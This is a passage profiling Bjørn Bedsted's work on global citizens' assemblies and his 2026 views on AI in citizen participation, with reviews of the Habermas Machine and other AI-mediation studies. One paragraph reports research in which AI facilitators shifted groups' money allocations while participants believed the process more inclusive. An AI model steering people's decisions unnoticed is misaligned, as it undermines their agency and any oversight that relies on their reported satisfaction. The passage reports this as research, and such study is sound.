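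The organisers wanted to hold national events before the global assembly. The University of Canberra's *Leading researchers call for global citizens assembly on genome editing* said in 2020 that those in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and China already had full funding. The British event, a citizens' jury, took place in September 2022. According to the charity Involve, its 22 members were all patients, relatives or carers affected by genetic disorders. They had direct experience of the subject but also a stake in it, so the jury was quite unlike the cross-section of the public that the *Science* article had described. In November 2022, more than two years after the article, the global assembly was still a proposal, according to Participedia.

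### The 2021 Global Assembly on climate

The Global Assembly on climate change took place earlier, in 2021. Its organisers picked 100 points around the world and found a community organisation near each to recruit and support one member. The members came from 49 countries. According to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*, they spent 68 hours together online between 7 October and 18 December, discussing how humanity could deal with the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. Bedsted's profile lists this as the third assembly he helped design and implement.

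The best account of how it went is *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation by 16 researchers. They interviewed 63 people, surveyed the assembly's members and analysed transcripts of the discussions. De Pryck and colleagues based their later study on this evaluation. Some of the evaluators were sympathetic to the idea from the start, and Nicole Curato, the first author, had signed the *Science* article.

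They found the membership fairly representative, with 77 per cent from the Global South, but the people in charge less so. Six of the ten central organisers came mainly from Europe, and five of the nine members of the committee that advised on speakers and information material were based in Europe or North America. The agenda concentrated on cutting emissions and largely left out adaptation to climate change, which is more urgent for many poor countries.

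De Pryck and colleagues also describe the practical difficulties of holding one conversation among people from around the world. The working language was English, so native speakers could answer one another directly, while other members had to wait for an interpreter, and many felt intimidated. Some women could not safely walk to a place with Wi-Fi for sessions late at night. World Wide Views had avoided these problems by letting people meet near home in their own language, but this meant there was no exchange between countries.

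The Global Assembly lasted far longer than World Wide Views and let its members write their own text, but this did not guarantee better deliberation. Many members treated the assembly as a class and the facilitators as teachers. One facilitator said that people often reworded the written material and would not say what they themselves thought. Critics had made a similar complaint about World Wide Views, that it made citizens passive recipients of expert opinion.

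The members presented a People's Declaration at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, in November. By starting in October, the organisers had repeated the timing problem that World Wide Views had in 2009. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, endorsed the assembly, but no individual country did. The declaration led to no COP decision or new agenda item. De Pryck and colleagues blame the balance of power in the negotiations and their complex, inflexible procedures. They also blame the declaration's rather general wording and the organisers' limited advocacy. They found only 56 English-language online news articles about the assembly.

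Its clearest achievement was to show that such an assembly could take place. Curato, Dryzek and colleagues (2025), in *Where next for global climate deliberation*, build on this "proof of concept" and argue for a larger and perhaps permanent role for citizens in global climate policy.

### KNOCA and the argument about speed

According to ASU, Bedsted has also been a principal at KNOCA, the Knowledge Network on Climate Assemblies, since 2020. His Danish profile lists him as a member of its management committee and the Board as its convenor. The network studies how governments commission and run climate assemblies and shares what works. KNOCA's *Climate assemblies* (2023) reports that the network had more than 600 members in 39 countries by April 2023, including officials, practitioners, academics and activists, and that the European Climate Foundation funded it.

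Those members differ in what they want from an assembly. Some activists hope that ordinary citizens will push through measures that elected politicians avoid. Others value assemblies because they make climate policy more legitimate, even when that takes longer.

The ASU discussion on 23 April 2026, at which Bedsted was a listed speaker, addressed this disagreement. The organisers' announcement describes World Wide Views as a project that put legitimacy and lasting solutions ahead of speed, at a time when climate scientists and activists were losing patience. After the Yellow Vest protests in France and the French citizens' convention on climate, activists embraced assemblies in the hope of getting legitimate, lasting solutions quickly. Extinction Rebellion made assemblies a core demand. The organisers think that assemblies have not resolved the conflict and that their influence is now fading.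 They also suggest that the loss of confidence in institutions may be a more urgent crisis than climate change.

That is the organisers' view, and Bedsted may not share it. His earlier statements leaned more towards legitimacy. He told Palmgren that the point of involving citizens is not to have them make laws, and that participation should supplement representative democracy. But in 2009 he and Klüver also expected people to accept costly climate measures more readily once somebody had listened to them. If they were right, a slower start could save time later. *Climate Assemblies* (Smith 2024), a report by KNOCA's chair, similarly argues that climate policy risks a backlash and reversal unless it answers both people who demand immediate action and people who find the pace too fast.

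The Danish assembly gives little support to either position. Its members called for speed, and Hagan summed up their message to politicians as "don't be afraid to make these decisions, just go for it". But there is little sign that policy moved faster as a result, and most Danes had never heard of the assembly, so it could hardly make climate measures more acceptable to them. The better-publicised French convention became the centre of a large public debate, but the University of Copenhagen researchers note that it did not fulfil its original political promises.

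## His findings and views on AI in citizen participation

Organisers of a citizens' assembly have to pay for travel, venues, catering and a moderator for every small group. Video meetings removed some of these costs during the pandemic, and artificial intelligence (AI) might remove more. In 2026, Bedsted co-wrote another report for STOA, on how the EU could use digital participation tools and what AI might add to them. These tools are software through which citizens give input to policymaking, such as surveys, forums and petition platforms.

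Bådum, Ladegaard and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *EU civic engagement*. Three of the ten authors, including Bedsted, work at Democracy X, three at the German institute IQIB, and four at DLR Projektträger, a German research-management agency that coordinated the work. According to DLR Projektträger's *Study* (2026), the team finished in January 2026 and presented its findings to the STOA panel on 12 March. The Parliament published the study in May.

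The team reviewed the academic literature and searched for tools, which produced 116 candidates. They kept the 94 that were designed for citizen participation or had demonstrably been used for it. Just over half of these were European. The researchers used an AI model for a first analysis of the tools and checked its results. They sorted the tools' functions into ten clusters: surveys, wiki-surveys (where participants add proposals and comment on them), forums, simulations, result processing, petitions, information provision, co-writing, whiteboards and video conferencing.

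Next they chose eleven cases. For each, they examined the software, read about the process and interviewed people with different interests in it. Finally, in an online workshop, European experts discussed the preliminary findings and where AI might lead. One of the cases was the online platform of the Conference on the Future of Europe. The Danish Board of Technology had helped to plan the conference's citizens' panels, so the study was not entirely an outsider's assessment.

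### What the study found about AI

Most of the tools had no AI, though those from the past three years were more likely to include it. Organisers who used AI mostly used it in the background, to translate, transcribe, group similar contributions and summarise them. Bådum and colleagues concluded that AI had not yet radically changed or improved citizen participation and did not expect it to do so soon.

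They were most positive about AI that gives people information, as a tool called Panoramic AI did at the French citizens' convention on end-of-life care (2022–2023). Such tools can look up passages in a checked set of documents before answering a question, and adapt the answer to the reader. But a language model may give two people different answers to the same question, so participants no longer share the same information. World Wide Views avoided this problem by giving everyone the same booklet.

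Results were more mixed when AI dealt with what participants said. In the German district of Siegen-Wittgenstein, a tool called DeliberAIde transcribed and summarised discussions at social-planning conferences in 2024. Transcription saves note-takers a lot of work, but dialects, accents and noise from neighbouring tables still cause errors. In Taiwan, the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform moderated video discussions automatically. It could manage speakers' turns and detect abusive language, but it did not press people for their reasons as a good human moderator would.

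AI translation matters most for the EU, which has many official languages. It might also have helped the members of the 2021 Global Assembly who had to wait for interpreters. The team found no successful example of live speech translation in citizen participation.

These AI cases date from 2022 to 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. The verdict that the technology is immature may already be out of date for transcription and translation. Other risks on the team's list depend less on how good the models are:

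- Bias in the training data can distort a summary without anyone noticing.
- Models can invent facts, and an early error can carry over into later steps.
- A summary can misrepresent a discussion because the model does not know which arguments mattered most.
- Participants and politicians may be unable to trace the final text back to what citizens said.
- Organisers may collect too much personal data, and commercial suppliers may not make clear where they store it or whether they train models on it.

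The experts at the workshop also warned of a political risk. Citizens may refuse to take part if they do not know who owns a tool or fear that somebody will use it to watch or manipulate them.

### The policy options

The study ends with ten policy options, of which the ninth is about AI. The first options concern institutions, and those about software come later. One of the first is that policymakers should specify, before a consultation starts, what mandate citizens have and how politicians and officials will deal with the results.

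Under option 9, officials would weigh the benefits and risks of each use of AI separately before adopting it. Bådum and colleagues describe three general approaches:

- **Early adoption:** the EU develops and tests new uses itself, pays for them and accepts that some will fail.
- **Gradual adoption:** it uses what already works and adds new functions as they become available.
- **Waiting:** it lets others experiment until they have found and solved the main problems.

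The team does not choose between these, which fits the Board's old view that a technology assessment need not end in a recommendation. It finds that AI has already proved useful for providing information, and that it has great potential for analysing large amounts of written input but still needs human checking. It considers AI that can lead a real deliberation a more distant and speculative prospect. The team also warns against treating AI as a direct replacement for a human task, because AI changes how people take part and what kind of result they produce.

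### Bedsted's own argument

The study is joint work, so it may not reflect Bedsted's own views. He gave those in *Can digital tools revive European democracy?*, an ESMH interview published in June 2026. He argued that trust in political institutions is falling and that policymakers struggle to find and carry out solutions to problems such as climate change. He also said that participation can make decisions more legitimate, and that governments are more likely to implement a policy successfully if they have considered citizens' wishes.

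Asked how the EU could improve its digital tools, Bedsted answered, "It's not really about the tools themselves." He wanted the EU to involve citizens for more purposes and at more stages of policymaking. Institutions, he said, often pick a tool before working out what they need it for and underestimate how many staff an online process requires. He thought digital tools worked best alongside face-to-face meetings.

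One of the study's cases supports him well, because two organisers used the same software for different purposes. In 2019 the French government used the platform Cap Collectif for its *Grand Débat National*, mainly to provide information, ask closed questions and collect proposals. Groups that distrusted the government set up their own consultation on the same platform, with open questions and room for discussion.

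Bedsted repeated the point on 9 June at STOA's workshop on "civic AI" in the European Parliament. According to Schröter's (2026) Eunews report, *Digital technology and artificial intelligence*, Bedsted considered institutional conditions far more important than technology. He accepted that digital tools could help and mentioned the study's proposal to involve people at several stages of the policy cycle. Another speaker, Peter Mechels of the project Fedivariety, agreed that the real shortage was of political will.

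Marco Cappato, founder of the campaign group Eumans, wanted more digitalisation and complained that Italian campaigners for euthanasia must collect signatures on paper in front of a public official. This is a good reason to modernise, but it also supports Bedsted, since the campaigners are held back by a rule and not a lack of software. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) makes the related argument that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

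In the interview, Bedsted saw two good uses for AI, translating between participants and making sense of large quantities of information. He mentioned privacy only briefly as a risk. His main objection was to AI that summarises citizens' views and presents the summary as the result. He said this means "taking agency away from citizens", and agency is the whole purpose of participation. Citizens are supposed to deliberate, negotiate and decide the outcome together.

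He then compared citizens with politicians. If AI can simply synthesise what citizens think, he argued, the same logic would make policymakers unnecessary too.

Bådum and colleagues make a shorter version of this objection in the study, writing that a statement synthesised by AI is not "truly owned by the participants". They treat this as one concern among many and see great potential in using AI to analyse what citizens write, provided that humans check the results. Bedsted treats ownership as the central problem, which human checking would not solve because even an accurate summary would not be the citizens' own work.

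He does not appear to have made any public statement on the wider risks of AI or on how governments should regulate it.

### When citizens can correct the draft

In the process Bedsted described, people write down their opinions, AI condenses them, and somebody announces what citizens think. Nobody asks the citizens whether the summary is right. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had already tested an alternative in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built an AI mediator at Google DeepMind that became known as the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It worked as follows:

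1. Up to five people each wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each person would rank them, and the system counted these predictions like votes in an election.
3. The participants ranked the leading drafts themselves and criticised the winner.
4. The system wrote revised statements, and the participants ranked those too. They then chose between the first winner and the best revision.

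The experiment involved 5,734 people in the UK. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases. Groups also moved closer together during the process.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), including several of the system's builders, returned to the experiment in their review *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* They report that people approved more of the statements after the round of criticism. Participants usually felt that they had influenced the result and almost never felt pressure to adopt a particular view.

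This answers part of Bedsted's objection well, because people who can criticise a draft and choose between versions still have some control over the outcome. But the participants never spoke to one another, so they did not negotiate anything. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 review that this may leave participants with less trust and empathy. They argue that people may be more honest in private, and that a method which could include far more of the people affected by a decision might be worth the loss.

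Henrik Skaug Sætra sides with Bedsted in The Loop's *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*. He argues that deliberation is about what happens when citizens meet as well as finding the best outcome. Whether AI mediation is acceptable therefore depends on the purpose of the participation. A summary that citizens have corrected may be enough if an official only needs to know where opinions overlap, but it is a poor substitute for meeting if citizens are supposed to work out a position together.

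Correction also becomes harder as groups grow. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would look for agreement at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, but the final text would be three steps away from what any of them wrote.

There is good reason to check the summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions from people in the United States and found that the summaries systematically under-represented minority views. Using another general-purpose AI model to check them worked poorly, because such models agreed only weakly with human judges. In the Habermas Machine experiment, however, the statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight after participants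 had criticised the first draft. The two studies used different systems and measures, but the contrast suggests that participants' corrections can change whose opinions end up in the text.

### Feeling in control and being in control

Some people report a stronger sense of ownership when AI is involved. *Lost in Translation* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of 75 people brainstormed for half an hour, both with a system that uses AI to support large-group deliberation and in an ordinary chat room. More than 80 per cent felt "more heard" and more ownership of the answers with the AI system. This seems to contradict Bedsted directly, although a chat room with 75 people is easy to improve on.

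In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) give a reason to distrust such reports. They ran two experiments with 879 people at Google DeepMind. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss by text how to divide money among three charities, and their decisions affected how the researchers paid out $7,200. The first experiment compared three AI models as facilitators. The second compared two styles of AI facilitation with no facilitator.

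AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred it, mostly because they found it more inclusive. However, the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal than before. The AI facilitators also shifted the share of money given to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI influenced their decisions.

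The conversations were very short and took place among strangers, and Parisi and colleagues did not test a human facilitator, who might also have steered the groups. Still, their findings strengthen Bedsted's argument in a way he did not mention. If people can feel included without having any more say, organisers cannot rely on a satisfaction survey to show whether citizens have kept their agency.

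Zaghouani (2026) proposes a more direct safeguard in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*. AI would first map the range of opinions without trying to reconcile them. It would then draft statements that include at least one minority criticism and name any remaining conflicts. Each clause would link to the contributions it was based on. To test a link, the system would remove a contribution, rewrite the clause without it and compare the two versions. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, and humans would have to approve the final text and could veto it.

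Nobody has yet shown that this works with real participants. It would make the summary much easier to contest, but citizens would still mostly react to machine-written text. Zaghouani also cites critics who think AI mediation puts too much emphasis on agreement, including Oleart, who co-wrote the "citizenwashing" criticism of the panel on virtual worlds. Oleart and Bedsted largely agree on this subject.

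*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) takes the opposing view, that AI can combine citizens' input without replacing their judgement. In one of its examples, a tool that suggested more constructive wording to people in political arguments improved their conversations without changing their views on policy. In another, a tool that recommended comments to read increased participation without making users feel less independent. But neither tool writes the group's conclusion, so Bedsted could accept both.

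Organisers also have a practical reason for caution. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study did not show them any AI output, so experience might change their minds. But an assembly needs sceptics among its members, and it could lose them at the recruitment stage.

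### The comparison with politicians

Bedsted's comparison is weaker than the rest of his argument. Politicians negotiate, but they also make binding decisions and answer to voters for them. Citizens' panels usually only advise, as Bedsted accepts. A government could therefore use AI to summarise citizens' advice and still need politicians to decide what to do with it.

The comparison is more useful as a warning about how people think of democracy. Anyone who sees democracy only as a way of adding up preferences will struggle to explain why citizens or parliaments should do the adding rather than AI. Some researchers are already moving in this direction. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a platform where AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because AI mediators save organisers time but still leave participants to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Bedsted thinks participation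 consists of that effort.

### The organisers of 2009

Bedsted's objection also applies to analysis by people. In the interview he criticised tools that merely collect citizens' input for "public authorities, researchers, or AI systems" to analyse. In 2009 he and his colleagues themselves condensed the votes and proposals of the World Wide Views participants into nine recommendations, and there is no sign that they asked the participants to approve the text. In this respect, the people who used the Habermas Machine had more control over the final text than the World Wide Views participants did.

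Some important differences favour Bedsted. The 2009 participants had deliberated face to face before the organisers began to summarise, and anyone could check the recommendations against the published votes. The organisers also put their names to the text. An AI system cannot take responsibility in that way, but the people who use it can, and they can also publish the original contributions.

These differences make the 2009 summary easier to defend, but it was still not the citizens' own work. Bedsted did not mention World Wide Views in the interview. Applied consistently, his principle would require participants to write the final text, or at least approve it, whether the summariser was a person or a machine. The Danish Climate Assembly came closer to this than World Wide Views because its members wrote their own recommendations.
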